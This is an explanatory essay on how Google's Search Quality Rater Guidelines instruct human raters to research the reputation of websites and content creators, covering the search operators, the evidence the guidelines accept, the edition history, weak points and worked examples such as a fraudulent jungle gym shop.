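# Reputation research in Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines

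## Who rates Google's search results and why they look up sources

Google pays outside contractors to score web pages and search results. These search quality raters work from a long public manual, the Search Quality Rater Guidelines ("the guidelines"). Much of the manual deals with things a rater can see on a page or on the results screen. But whenever raters score the quality of a page, Google also requires them to search for what independent sources say about the website, and about the author too if the website's owner did not make the content. Google calls this reputation research. Teachers and librarians try to teach students much the same habit.

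### The raters

*Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), Google's short public overview of the programme, puts the number of raters at about 16,000. Some 7,000 were in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America, and together they spoke more than 80 languages. Outside vendors employ the raters, who must pass a test on the guidelines. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, by Google's public liaison for search, Sullivan (2020), gave the number only as "more than 10,000", which is too imprecise to show how much the workforce had grown by 2023.

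The count of 16,000 is out of date and gives only a rough size for the workforce. In January 2024 Google cancelled its contract with Appen, an Australian data company whose subsidiary RaterLabs employed raters. The contract ran until 19 March. Vice, in *Google Cuts Thousands of Workers Improving Search*, reported that the decision would affect over 2,000 people, which it called roughly a tenth of the workforce, though it is closer to an eighth of 16,000. Part of the loss may have been a change of vendor, because Search Engine Journal, in *Google Terminates Contract With Appen For Search Quality Raters* (2024), had noticed new job listings for raters by 26 January. An explainer by a trade journalist, Rijo (2026), *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, still uses the 2023 number.

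Appen's raters earned as little as $10 an hour until early 2023, when they won a rate of $15. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024), they had no sick pay or health benefits, and many took the work because they were caring for relatives, were ill or disabled themselves, or lived where nothing better was available. This account gives some idea of who the raters are, but it comes from a union in the middle of a dispute and covers one vendor's workers in the United States and Canada.

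Google does not ask raters to be experts in the subjects they rate. According to the current edition of its *General Guidelines* (2025), judging page quality requires ordinary experience of using the web in one's own locale, a thorough knowledge of the guidelines, and practice. Raters are supposed to represent the people of their locale and set aside their own opinions, religion and politics. So a rater with no medical training may well have to score a page about the symptoms of a heart attack. Reputation research is attractive partly because a rater who cannot check the cardiology may still be able to find out what cardiologists think of the publisher.

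### What a rating task looks like

As early as September 2008, Google (2008) described trained evaluators who sometimes saw a single result for a query and sometimes saw whole sets of results "side by side" with alternatives. Google now draws a sample of searches, perhaps a few hundred, to study a kind of query or a proposed change to its ranking systems, and a group of raters works through it. In a side-by-side experiment, each rater sees one set of results with the change and one without, and reports which is better and why. Other tasks are narrower. To test a spelling system, for instance, raters judge whether the original query contains a misspelling and whether the proposed correction is right.

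Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments for 2023, both nearly twice the totals Sullivan gave for 2019. Google launched 4,781 changes to search that year, after a review that also drew on experiments with live traffic.

Raters use two separate scales. The Page Quality scale measures how well a page achieves its purpose. The rater receives a web address and a grid for notes, works out what the page is for, and checks whether it is deceptive or harmful. If it is, the rater gives it the lowest score. If not, the rater chooses Lowest, Low, Medium, High or Highest, or a half-step in between. The Needs Met scale measures how useful a result is to the person who made a particular search, and runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. For this rating, the rater has to start from the query and the searcher's location.

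A page can have high Page Quality and still fail completely as an answer to a search. Google gives the example of someone in Anaheim, California, who searches for "batman". A page about Batman, a city in Turkey, could be accurate, well written and produced by people who know the place, and its Page Quality could be high. It would still get Fails to Meet for that search, because almost nobody typing the word in California wants the Turkish city.

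Google requires raters to research reputation for the Page Quality rating, though in practice one job can involve both scales. Sullivan describes a rater assessing results for "carrot cake recipe". The rater considers whether the instructions are easy to follow and the pictures help, then checks online whether the author has cooking credentials, whether other food websites have profiled the author, and whether the author's other recipes have good reviews.

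Four more terms come up constantly in the guidelines.

The main content is any part of a page that directly helps it achieve its purpose, such as the article on a news page or the converter on a currency conversion page. The rest is either advertising or supplementary content, such as navigation links.

The content creator is the person or organisation that made the content. On a company's homepage this is normally the company, on a magazine's website it is the journalist, and on a video-sharing site it is whoever runs the channel. An alias is enough to identify the creator where people commonly post under one. The distinction between creator and platform matters for reputation research because a respected platform can carry the work of someone with a very bad record, or vice versa.

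E-E-A-T stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Trust is the most important, and means how accurate, honest, safe and reliable the page is. The other three help a rater assess trust.

"Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics are those on which bad information could significantly harm society or someone's health, finances or safety. Google treats this as a spectrum, with tsunami evacuation routes clearly at the YMYL end, replacing a toothbrush somewhere in the middle, and how often to wash jeans at the other end. It applies its strictest Page Quality standards to topics at the YMYL end.

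### What the ratings do

Google says that no single rating can move a page up or down in its results. It explains that people could never rate every page on the open web individually, and that the pages keep changing. The blogger with the carrot cake recipe therefore doesn't lose traffic just because one rater found a bad review.

Google uses ratings in the aggregate to measure how well its search systems are working. Rijo recounts 2023 court testimony in which Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, explained the method. Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into an information satisfaction score for the whole sample, from 0 to 100. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower this score by about half a point.

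Google uses ratings for more than measurement. It tells raters that their work also helps to improve search engines by supplying examples of helpful and unhelpful results, and court records show that ranking systems learn from some of the data. The assurance about "no single rating" is therefore narrower than it may sound. Averaging thousands of ratings mostly removes the effect of one rater's careless search, but it does not correct a mistake that most raters make in the same way. If raters tended to think well of any organisation with a long Wikipedia article, for example, that bias would remain in the average and could affect both the measurements and the examples.

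### Lateral and vertical reading

Lateral reading means judging an unfamiliar source by leaving it and checking what others say about it. The term comes from research on how professional fact-checkers use the web. Suppose a parent looking for advice on a child's ear infection finds an article from an institute with an official-sounding name. The parent could stay on the site, read the article closely, look over the references, and find a street address and a doctor's photograph on the "About us" page. This is vertical reading. To read laterally, the parent would leave after a few seconds and search for the institute's name in a new tab. The parent might then find a newspaper report that the institute belongs to a company that sells ear drops.

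When readers judge a site vertically, by looking only at the site itself, its maker controls nearly everything they see. A street address can make a site look legitimate, for example, but is easy to add.

Google's rule for raters is lateral reading in this sense. Raters must find out what outside, independent sources say about a website or content creator, and trust those sources where they contradict what the website or creator claims. Google's reason is that content can look fine on the surface while a search exposes a scam or fraud. The guidelines add, "You never know what you will find unless you look!", and the next sentence requires reputation research on every Page Quality task.

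That is a practical argument about scams, and the rule does not rest on the research into fact-checkers, though both involve the same behaviour. Experiments on lateral reading are therefore evidence about the rule only to the extent that their participants were doing something like a rater's job.

A rater's job differs from lateral reading in at least one way that could matter. Lateral readers leave a page early to decide whether it deserves their attention, but raters have to examine it regardless. Google asks them to spend a few minutes on the main content, play the game if the page is a game, and put a product in the shopping cart if it is a shop. It also asks them to read the site's description of itself as a starting point, though that description may not be trustworthy. Reputation research adds a lateral step to a lot of vertical reading, and a rater may well have formed an impression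 of the site before beginning the search.

### From leaked copies to the present edition

Rijo reports that copies of the guidelines leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, before Google published them. The 2011 copy had 125 pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015). In 2013 Google released a 43-page abridged edition, while raters were using a 161-page version. Google officially released the full manual, at 160 pages, on 19 November 2015.

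Google has revised the guidelines many times since. It said its October 2021 update mostly clarified the language and organisation, and that it included "refreshed and modernized guidance" on researching a website's reputation. In December 2022, Google added experience, the first E in E-E-A-T. The January 2025 edition grew from 170 pages to 181 and defined generative AI for the first time.

The 182-page edition of 11 September 2025 was still current when Rijo wrote in October 2026. Google told Search Engine Land, in *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, that this revision consisted of small clarifications and a handful of new examples. *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google also added an explanation of main content and how raters judge it to its advice for website owners,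 but that advice is on a help page separate from the guidelines.

Some of those examples concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes in reply to a search. They are one kind of generated answer, which is text that an AI model composes for a query, often with links to sources. In a risk assessment prepared for the European Commission, Google (2025) listed search quality rating programmes and side-by-side comparisons among the ways it tests every search feature, including AI Overviews, before launch.

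Reputation research is harder to apply to a generated answer, though. The rule depends on there being a website and a creator whose names the rater can search for. An AI Overview may draw on half a dozen websites of very different quality, and a link to a respected hospital doesn't guarantee that the hospital's page supports the sentence beside it. Can a written rule get thousands of paid people to check sources well, and if it can, would the same rule help people rate generated answers?

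## What the guidelines tell raters to search for

Google's instructions for reputation research take up four of the 182 pages in the September 2025 edition, with a few more pages on working out whose reputation to look up. Google gives raters searches they can copy and seven worked examples, but some of the instructions leave nearly everything to the rater, including how to recognise an expert in a field the rater doesn't know.

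### Whose reputation to look up

Raters need a name to search for a reputation, so they start by checking the website to find out who is responsible for it and who made the main content. Most sites name their owner on an "about us" or "contact us" page. Google expects owners to be open about this, since shops want customers to feel comfortable buying from them and artists want recognition. Finding out who made the content is sometimes harder, depending on the kind of page.

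On a firm's homepage or a shop's product page, Google treats the website as the creator, even if a hired web developer built the site or customers have left many comments on the page. The rater has one reputation to research. A magazine article usually involves two, the magazine's and the journalist's. A forum thread has no primary creator, and its contributors may give only usernames.

People and companies also publish in several places. A newspaper might have its own website, upload videos to a sharing site and post updates on social media. In each case, Google wants the rater to research the newspaper, not just the account where the page appeared.

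The rater also needs the homepage's address for the searches. Clicking on the site's logo usually leads to the homepage. If it doesn't, the rater can delete everything in the address after ".com". In one of Google's examples, a page about Harvard Medical School, the logo leads to hms.harvard.edu, so Google counts that as the homepage rather than harvard.edu. A search that excludes hms.harvard.edu can therefore still return pages from the rest of the university, which is not an independent source on its own medical school.

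### The four searches

Google uses IBM's website as its example and tells raters to try "one or more" of these searches on Google:

- `ibm -site:ibm.com` finds pages that mention IBM and leaves out everything on ibm.com. It should bring up news reports, encyclopedia articles and other people's writing about the company.
- `"ibm.com" -site:ibm.com` finds pages outside the site that mention its web address. The quotation marks make Google look for exactly that string, so the results are more likely to be about the website than about the company in general.
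- `ibm reviews -site:ibm.com` finds outside reviews of the company.
- `"ibm.com" reviews -site:ibm.com` finds outside reviews that mention the address.

The two searches for the web address are less natural to type, but they help when a company shares its name with another firm or has an ordinary word as its name. They also suit online-only shops, because angry customers may remember the address better than the name of the company behind it.

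The important part of the search is `-site:ibm.com`, which removes IBM's own website from the results. Without the hyphen, it would restrict the search to that website. A plain search for a company's name tends to bring up many of the company's own pages, and a hurried rater could click on one and read more of the company's claims about itself. Oddly, one of Google's worked examples omits the operator. The sample search for the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, is just the address, clevelandclinic.org.

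Excluding a company's website from the search doesn't exclude everything the company wrote. Google warns that IBM's official social media pages may still appear, and that they are not independent sources about IBM. The same must be true of press releases on news sites, articles the company paid for, and websites belonging to its other brands. Google doesn't list these, so raters have to notice them themselves, though it links to Wikipedia's advice on identifying independent sources.

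After these searches, the rater looks for news and encyclopedia articles. Google's sample search is `ibm site:en.wikipedia.org`, which, without a hyphen before `site:`, searches only the English Wikipedia. These articles may mention awards or controversies. Some carry a notice that editors disagree about the content or that it is out of date, and Google tells raters to treat this as a possible sign that they need to do more research.

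The example that best shows why the procedure is useful is a shop selling children's jungle gyms. Google describes the shop's website as "perfectly fine-looking". Outside the site, a rater would find a very low rating on a business review site, a news article about financial fraud, and reports on several other websites from customers who had sent money and received nothing. The rater would learn none of this from the product page, however carefully they examined it.

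### What counts as evidence

According to Google, a website's reputation is based on the experience of real users and the opinions of experts. Raters can learn about it from news and magazine articles, Wikipedia, blog posts, forum discussions, expert recommendations and ratings from independent organisations. Google tells raters to look for information written by a person or an organisation and to be sceptical of what a website claims about itself, particularly where there is a clear conflict of interest.

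The guidelines rule out statistics and other "machine-compiled information", such as Similarweb's estimates of how many people visit a website. Google says traffic is not evidence of a good or bad reputation. This seems right, since a fraudulent website may have many visitors.

In its instructions for the Highest rating, however, Google allows popularity, user engagement and user reviews as evidence of reputation for websites on non-YMYL topics. For example, it treats the popularity of a "very popular" wedding planning site as a very positive reputation. This is compatible with the instruction to ignore visitor numbers if a rater can learn that a site is popular from what people write about it. But the distinction is hard to apply, because a rater could reasonably think that a site with ten million visitors a month must be popular.

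#### Reputation for what?

Raters have to judge a website's reputation on the topic of the page. A website may be many people's first choice for humorous videos and still be a bad source of financial information, so its fame for comedy shouldn't help its page on pensions. None of the four sample searches includes a topic, so a rater has to either add a word such as "medical" to the search or consider the topic when reading the results.

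On YMYL topics, Google wants raters to rely on the opinions of experts in the field. It regards a recommendation from a professional society as strong evidence of a good reputation. For a page about diabetes, an endorsement from an association of endocrinologists should therefore outweigh praise from many readers. In the last step of the procedure, the rater checks that the sources have expertise in the topic.

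This means the rater doesn't have to judge the medicine, but they still have to judge the experts. A rater who hasn't heard of either of two medical associations has to work out which one doctors take seriously, and both may have impressive names. Presumably the rater could research the association the same way as the website, but Google gives no instructions for this, and at some point the rater has to trust a source without researching it.

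Google's medical example doesn't follow the topic rule very strictly. It quotes Wikipedia's statement that the Cleveland Clinic is among the top four hospitals in the United States, adds that news articles in the references can confirm this, and concludes that users can trust medical information on the clinic's website. That conclusion is probably correct, but a hospital ranking is mainly about how well a hospital treats its patients. The topic rule would seem to forbid inferring the quality of the hospital's web pages from it, or at least to make a rater think before doing so.

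#### Customer reviews

For shops and other businesses, Google accepts a large number of "detailed, trustworthy, positive user reviews" as evidence of a good reputation. It also warns that anyone can write a review, including the site's owner or someone the owner has hired, so raters should be sceptical of both praise and complaints.

Google advises raters to find and read as many reviews as possible, because a star rating alone is little evidence of reputation. Every large shop gets some bad reviews, so one customer's complaint about a rude clerk or late parcel shouldn't count against it, but credible reports of fraud are evidence of an extremely negative reputation. Reading the reviews takes time, and a rater paid by the task or held to a time limit has a reason to look only at the star rating.

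The advice works better for exposing bad shops than for confirming good ones, because a fraudulent shop can buy praise but can't easily delete cheated customers' complaints from websites it doesn't own. A rater who finds only praise has learned less, especially if the shop is new.

#### Individual creators

For people who write or research professionally, Google suggests looking at degrees, employment history, citations, the views of their peers and whether they have co-written work with experts. For influencers, who earn money from their social media accounts, raters may find news articles and comments by other influencers in the same field. For ordinary people who post on forums or social media, Google says raters may find "informal reputation information on the page itself", such as other users' comments about them.

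That last suggestion is vertical reading. Comments on a page come from other people, so they have some value, but on many platforms the creator can delete hostile ones. Commenters are also self-selected, since most people who comment under a video about curing allergies with magnets chose to watch it.

Google gives raters no sample search for a person, which is strange because many of the pages they rate have named authors. Personal names are harder to search for than web addresses. A rater looking up a health writer called David Brown has to work out which results are about the right David Brown, and there is no single website to exclude. Details of degrees and past jobs also tend to come from biographies that authors wrote themselves, so a careful rater would check these on a university's or employer's website.

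#### Finding nothing

Reputation searches often find nothing useful. Google tells raters not to count this for or against a small website, because many local businesses and community groups depend on word of mouth. The same rule applies to ordinary people who post under their own name or an alias.

A dishonest website may also have no reputation. A fake shop that opened last week hasn't had time to draw complaints, so to a rater who searches for it, it looks much like an equally new honest shop. Google tells raters to pay extra attention to the other aspects of page quality in these cases, especially on YMYL topics. Raters can see most of these aspects on the site itself. Reputation research is therefore least helpful for new, obscure websites, where raters would most want outside information.

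Google also doesn't tell raters what to conclude if they find no information about a large website, a well-known creator or someone who publishes professionally, though it expects them to find at least some. Suppose a site calls itself a leading national institute for cancer research, and no newspaper, hospital or professional society has ever mentioned it. A fact-checker would find that very suspicious. A rater could reach the same conclusion, since other organizations would have mentioned a real institute of that kind, but a rater who remembered only that finding nothing is "not indicative of high or low quality" might not count it against the site. Google wrote those words about small websites, and this site's claim to be large is in doubt.

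### How the instructions have changed

Google has required raters to do some form of reputation research for years, but it has changed both what they must research and how it words the requirement. In July 2018, it extended the research from websites to the people who make the content. Search Engine Roundtable dates that update to 20 July, and Rijo describes it as a rewrite that centered much of the language about quality on expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness.

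Search Engine Land's *Google updates its search quality rating guidelines* quotes Jennifer Slegg, a writer who follows changes to the manual. She called the attention to creators the most noticeable change for people who make content. She said it covered videos and social media as well as articles, and connected it with worries about fake news and conspiracy theories. She also thought many websites would need to improve their authors' biographies. This may have been good business advice, but reputation research is supposed to check what authors' own sites say about them.

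By May 2019 the manual had a section headed "Reputation of the Website or Creator of the Main Content", according to the contents list in that month's edition. The December 2019 edition had the same heading, and its instructions were more specific than today's. Google named websites where raters could look for reviews, advised raters how to interpret one of them, and said the rating tasks would include links to help with the research. Later editions have dropped much of this detail.

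| | December 2019 | December 2022 and September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to research | Necessary for all websites | Required for all Page Quality tasks |
| Review sites named | Yelp, Better Business Bureau, Amazon, Google Shopping | None |
| Searching for a creator | Try the person's name or alias | No sample search |
| Sources that aren't independent | Those by the website, the company or the individual | Those by the website or the company |
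| Good customer reviews | A large number of positive reviews | A large number of detailed, trustworthy, positive reviews |
| Finding nothing | Neutral for small organisations | Neutral for small websites and for ordinary people who post |

Some of these changes make sense. A list of mostly American review sites is of little use to a rater in Jakarta, and looking for detailed, trustworthy reviews is better than just counting reviews. The newer text also covers social media and individual creators more fully.

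Other cuts removed useful information. In 2019 Google explained that a business could have a high rating from the Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit organisation that collects complaints, because the bureau knew very little about it. A very low rating was more informative, since it usually meant several unresolved complaints. Google also warned raters not to assume that websites they used themselves had a good reputation, and told them that some website owners had read the guidelines and were writing their own "reviews" on review sites. Google now warns raters only that an owner might do this.

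The October 2021 edition changed when raters had to research reputation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On October 19th* (2021) reports that the manual shrank from 175 pages to 172, and Google's list of changes mentioned only "refreshed guidance" on how to research reputation. In Search Engine Journal's *5 New Google Quality Rater Guidelines Updates & Why They Matter* (2021), search consultant Lily Ray compared the old and new wording and found that Google had deleted the statement that reputation research was necessary for all websites. Raters now had to do it only "to the extent that an established reputation can be found".

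That wording is hard to follow, because a rater can't know whether a website has an established reputation before searching for one. It may have meant only that raters didn't have to keep looking for a reputation that doesn't exist. But it could also have given a busy rater an excuse to skip the search for any site that looked obscure.

Ray also noticed that Google had added that user reviews help more in judging an online shop than a medical information website, and had replaced a reference to topics needing "a high level of authoritativeness or expertise" with one to informational YMYL topics. Google had also removed the Pulitzer Prize as an example of evidence for a newspaper's good reputation, an example it had added and removed before.

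Fourteen months later, in the December 2022 edition, Google again required reputation research for all Page Quality tasks, in the same words it uses now. In its list of changes for that edition, Google wrote that it had "refined/expanded" the guidance on reputation, but didn't mention restoring the requirement. Google doesn't explain either change in these lists, so it's unclear whether the softer version caused problems or was just badly worded.

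Raters still follow the instructions for researching a reputation that Google wrote in 2022. The lists of changes from November 2023 to September 2025 contain nothing about them.

### Weak points in the procedure

#### Google's results as evidence about Google's results

Google uses ratings to check whether its search engine ranks good pages highly, and it tells raters to look for evidence about those pages on Google. One could object that this is circular. Suppose Google ranks flattering articles about a company near the top of its results and a newspaper's investigation on the fifth page. A rater who searches for the company reads the flattering articles and gives its website a good rating. If Google also ranks the website highly, the rating seems to confirm that Google's ranking systems are working.

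The guidelines instruct raters to search "on Google". The claim that this distorts the ratings is an inference, and nothing in the guidelines shows how often it happens.

The procedure isn't fully circular. The rater judges a website's reputation from what journalists or customers wrote about it, and the website's own position in the results plays no part. The journalists didn't consult Google's ranking systems before writing. A search also returns several results, so one critical article in sixth place may be enough to alert the rater.

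The objection is serious only if the same fault promotes both the website and the favourable pages about it. This could happen when a company works hard to manipulate search results. For example, a supplement seller that pays for hundreds of friendly articles full of links might both raise its own pages in the results and fill the reputation search with praise. Google knew by 2019 that some owners were writing reviews after reading the guidelines, so it is plausible that people would try to influence raters.

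To measure how much this matters, Google could give the same pages to two groups of raters, have one group research reputation on Google and the other on a rival search engine, and compare the scores. If the scores were nearly the same, the objection would be much weaker.

#### Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles appear in five of Google's seven worked examples, including all four in which the reputation is good. For The Christian Science Monitor, an American newspaper, and kernel.org, which distributes the source code of the Linux operating system, the only article Google lists is from Wikipedia. The passage Google quotes about kernel.org explains what the site is for but doesn't include anyone's opinion of it, so the rater has to infer that the official home of Linux is a good source on Linux.

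Google has become slightly less open about this dependence on Wikipedia. In 2019, it told raters in the step on finding articles that [Wikipedia] could be "a good source of information" about companies. That step now refers to "informational articles", but its only sample search is still the one for the English Wikipedia.

Wikipedia is a good place to start because it is quick to read, it lists its sources, and editors mark articles they consider unreliable. In the Cleveland Clinic example, Google also points to the references. But most websites have no Wikipedia article, and editors write more about large, old and English-speaking organisations. A rater who treats an article as a mark of quality would favour those organisations. This bias is an inference from the examples, and the rule about finding no reputation information should reduce it if raters follow it. But examples are easier to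 remember than rules, and no worked example here shows a good website with no reputation at all.

Nearly all the websites named in the examples are American, which is a further problem for raters outside the English-speaking world. These raters would presumably search the Wikipedia in their own language, which may be much smaller, or rely more on news and forums.

#### AI summaries

Google wrote these instructions before it launched AI Overviews. A rater who now searches for a company's name and the word "reviews" may see an AI-written summary of its reputation above the links. According to Search Engine Land, Google left the overall guidance unchanged in September 2025, and the pages on reputation research don't mention AI summaries.

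It's easy to verify that omission, but not how raters deal with the summaries. It's also unclear how often a summary appears when a search contains an operator such as `-site:`. Read strictly, the existing rule would exclude the summaries, since Google asks for information written by a person or organisation and rejects what a machine has compiled. But Google's example of machine-compiled information is visitor statistics, which don't look much like a fluent paragraph about a company's complaints and awards.

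A rater who relied on such a summary would find it hard to apply the test of independence. The statement that a clinic is "widely respected for its research" might come from a medical journal or from the clinic's own press release on a news site, and it would read the same in the summary either way. The rater could find out by opening the links and judging each source separately, as the 2022 instructions would require for ordinary search results, but Google hasn't yet told raters to do this.

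## How reputation changes a page's rating

A bad enough reputation can determine a page's rating on its own, but a good one helps only if the page has no serious faults. Google tells raters which questions to settle first, and that order explains much of the difference. It doesn't give them a formula for combining their findings.

### The order of decisions

A rater first works out the page's true purpose. If the purpose is harmful, or the page deceives people about its purpose or who is responsible for it, the rater must rate it Lowest. Google's examples include a page that recommends products based on "testing" that never took place.

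The rater then considers whether the page could cause harm. At this step, the rater gives a Lowest rating to pages that encourage violence or dangerous behaviour, pages with harmful misinformation, spam, and websites that people shouldn't trust, such as probable scams.

If the page passes both checks, the rater judges how well it achieves its purpose. The rater waits until this step to weigh the main content, E-E-A-T, the title, the advertising, the information about who runs the site, and the site's reputation.

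Google describes the first two steps as a quick screening process, but raters can't always do them quickly. They can recognise a page of gibberish in seconds. To find out that a respectable-looking shop is a fraud, they have to research its reputation, which they may need to do before they can finish the second step. The steps make more sense as an order of priority. A credible report of fraud determines the rating, even if the rater finds it after forming a good impression of the product photographs.

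### The standard for each rating

Google sets a different standard of reputation for each level of the scale:

| Rating | Reputation that fits it |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Extremely negative, so that many people would consider the website untrustworthy |
| Low | Mildly negative, without malice or financial fraud |
| Medium | Nothing worrying, but not good enough for a higher rating |
| High | Positive for the topic of the page |
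| Highest | Very positive for the topic. On YMYL topics this often means recommendations from known experts or professional societies. On other topics it means that people see the site as one of the best sources online |

Whether a page gets Low or Lowest depends mostly on what the website has done, rather than on how many complaints it has received. A furniture shop with two hundred complaints about late deliveries would probably get Low, while a shop with twenty credible reports of taking money and sending nothing would get Lowest.

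Google gives three examples of extremely negative reputations, all involving serious wrongdoing: the jungle gym shop, an eyewear shop, and a charity for veterans in hospital. Wikipedia and New York Times articles describe how the eyewear shop swindled people and physically threatened those who complained. News sites and charity watchdogs reported fraud and financial mishandling at the charity. Every page on these websites gets the Lowest rating, so a map of the charity's offices would get the same rating as its appeal for donations.

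The rule for Lowest is carelessly worded. Its heading refers to the reputation of the website *or* the content creator, but in the instruction below it, Google tells raters to use Lowest if the website *and* the creator have an extremely negative reputation. Taken literally, the instruction would not cover a notorious swindler who posts videos on a respectable platform. The "or" in the heading makes more sense, and Google also uses "or" in the rule for Low.

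For the higher ratings, the relevant reputation is that of whoever is responsible for the main content. A newspaper's reputation can be a reason to rate its articles High, but for a post on social media the reputation has to be that of the person who posted it. Google doesn't always follow this rule. Its examples of Highest pages include a music video by the band OK Go and an amateur film about a cat, both on a video-sharing website. Google cites the website's good reputation for official music videos in the first case and for "cute cat videos" in the second.

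Google cites reputation more often towards the top of the scale. Of its 13 main examples of High pages, 8 list a positive reputation among the reasons for the rating. Of its 23 main examples of Highest pages, 19 list a very positive reputation, including all 9 that Google marks as YMYL. These are teaching examples, not a sample of real ratings. Google says that a page can get High or even Highest without any reputation information, but a rater who learned mainly from these examples could easily conclude that a Highest medical page needs a famous publisher.

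### Why a bad reputation counts for more

A mildly negative reputation is enough for a Low rating, because a page needs only one Low attribute to be rated Low. A page can also earn a High rating with just one of good main content, a positive reputation or a high level of E-E-A-T, although a positive reputation can't make up for every fault.

A good reputation can't make up for a lack of E-E-A-T. One of Google's examples is a cooking website that offers tax forms to download. Even if the site is well known for its recipes, people have no reason to trust it about tax, so the page gets a Low rating.

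A good reputation does not excuse harm. Google tells raters to give a Lowest rating to any page with harmfully misleading information, whoever published it, and to check pages from governments, universities and charities for harm as they would any others. Its examples of such information include false election dates, so an article with the wrong polling day would get Lowest even if an award-winning newspaper published it by mistake.

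To apply this rule, raters have to look up the claim as well as the publisher. Google tells them to research important claims as far as time allows, and to look for expert consensus when they are unsure. A rater who checked only that a hospital was highly respected could miss a dangerous mistake on its website.

An extremely negative reputation gives every page on a website a bad rating, but a positive one helps only pages on the topic that earned it. Google gives a High rating to a game about an animal on a website with a reputation for teaching children about animals. It gives only a Medium rating to a short recipe for cherry-topped cake on a site known for its content about animals and the environment.

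Even on the right topic, reputation leaves plenty of room for the content to matter. Google has several examples of error pages on websites with good reputations:

- A newspaper's page that failed to load, without any error message, gets Low.
- A well-known shop's page with a bare-minimum error message gets Medium.
- An error page with useful tips and a search box gets High.
- An error page with an original cartoon gets Highest, partly because the publication is famous for its cartoons.

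It is reasonable to treat good and bad reputations unequally, because a respected publisher can still make a mistake, while a business that has robbed its customers is a risk on every page. But Google sets no time limit on a bad reputation, so a company with honest new owners might keep getting the Lowest rating for what the previous owners did.

Despite the rule about a single Low attribute, Google also allows a Medium rating for "mixed" pages, which have some signs of High quality and one sign, or mild signs, of Low. One example is a forum thread about washing ballet shoes. Distracting material makes it hard to read, but the dancers who post there have a lot of experience washing the shoes. Another is a thread on an auction website's forum, with little discussion but a high level of expertise.

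Both threads have high E-E-A-T and some other fault, so they don't contradict the rule that nothing can replace E-E-A-T. Google gives no example of an excellent page from a source with a mildly negative reputation. Careful raters could disagree about such a page, rating it Low for its single bad attribute or Medium because they consider it mixed.

### Three kinds of evidence for E-E-A-T

Google lets raters judge E-E-A-T from one or more of three sources: what a website or creator says about itself, what other people say about it, and what raters can see on the page. Only finding out what other people say is lateral reading.

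A rater can sometimes give a page the Lowest rating based only on the website's description of itself. One of Google's examples is an article about switching babies from breast milk to whole milk, on a blog that promises to help parents make informed decisions. According to the site's terms of use, an AI model may have partly written some of the articles, which are only for "AI enthusiasts", not the general public.

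The page itself can be good evidence of a skill when the skill is visible. A rater can watch a hairdresser at work in a video and read the comments underneath. Google gives a chocolate chip cookie recipe the Highest rating because its author has documented her extensive experiments with it, and Google doesn't mention her reputation. A video of a cardiologist talking would be much weaker evidence, because an actor could say the same words.

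Google sometimes accepts expertise that a rater can't see. It considers a woman on a knitting forum an expert because she has been knitting socks for over 20 years, which presumably she said herself. This is fine for socks. For medical pages it is much stricter, as three of its examples show:

- A page about seasonal flu gets Highest. It comes from a website with a reputation as one of the best medical resources online.
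- A page about how long flu lasts gets Low, because there is no evidence that the author has medical expertise.
- A badly written page about curing stomach flu gets Lowest, because its advice conflicts with standard medical guidance.

(Stomach flu is a different illness from influenza, but Google explains why all three pages are YMYL with the same sentence about deaths from "the flu". Checking medical accuracy without medical training is hard.)

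Having no reputation is supposed to be neutral for an unknown writer, but it can indirectly hurt a medical page. On medical topics, Google treats having no evidence of expertise as a reason for a Low rating. If the writer hasn't posted any credentials, outside sources may be the only place a rater could find that evidence.

Reputation also overlaps with authoritativeness, which Google defines as being known as a go-to source for the topic. Google rates kernel.org Highest for both a very positive reputation and a very high level of E-E-A-T, and the only outside evidence it offers for either is one quotation from Wikipedia. A rater who recorded both might mistake that one piece of evidence for two findings that agree.

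### The jungle gym shop and a fish and chip restaurant

Suppose a rater tries the jungle gym shop's cart, finds a returns policy and is leaning towards High. The rater then researches the shop's reputation and, because of what they find, lowers the rating to Lowest.

Google uses a local fish and chip restaurant as an example of a small business whose page gets a High rating. On the page, the restaurant says when it opened and what visitors can expect, and other pages give the address and the menu. Google justifies the rating by saying that the content is original and took effort, and that a restaurant is the go-to source for information about itself. Google doesn't mention reputation, so the page could still get High if a rater searched for the restaurant and found nothing.

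The restaurant's rating is based entirely on vertical reading, which means reading the site itself. That seems acceptable because an out-of-date menu does little harm. The jungle gym shop is also the go-to source for its own prices, but it takes people's money before delivering anything. Google expects more from websites that handle payments, and a shop with too little contact or customer service information gets a Low rating even if nobody has complained about it.

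Raters can also identify some dishonest shops that have no reputation yet. Another of Google's examples is a shop that sells Nike Air Jordan shoes and gives inadequate contact information. Its shipping page names an apparently unrelated company, and its homepage displays the Better Business Bureau's logo with no sign of a connection to the bureau. The example page gets a Lowest rating based on the site alone. Raters may use Lowest whenever they strongly suspect a scam, even without proof. If they can't confirm a suspicion by searching, Google tells them to explore the site carefully.

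### Borrowed and invented reputations

Reputation research can mislead a rater if the good reputation belongs to someone else. Rijo reports that the January 2025 edition defined two ways of exploiting someone else's reputation, "expired domain abuse" and "site reputation abuse". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025), Google wanted the sections on the Lowest and Low ratings to match its search spam policies more closely.

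Expired domain abuse means buying a web address that its owner has given up and using its reputation to attract visitors to content of little value. The address ruralschools.org once belonged to an organisation concerned with rural education, but by the time Google used it as an example, the site was about the Hong Kong lottery. A search for the address might still turn up independent, sincere praise for the education group. Google tells raters to look at older copies of a site in the Internet Archive when its address doesn't fit its content.

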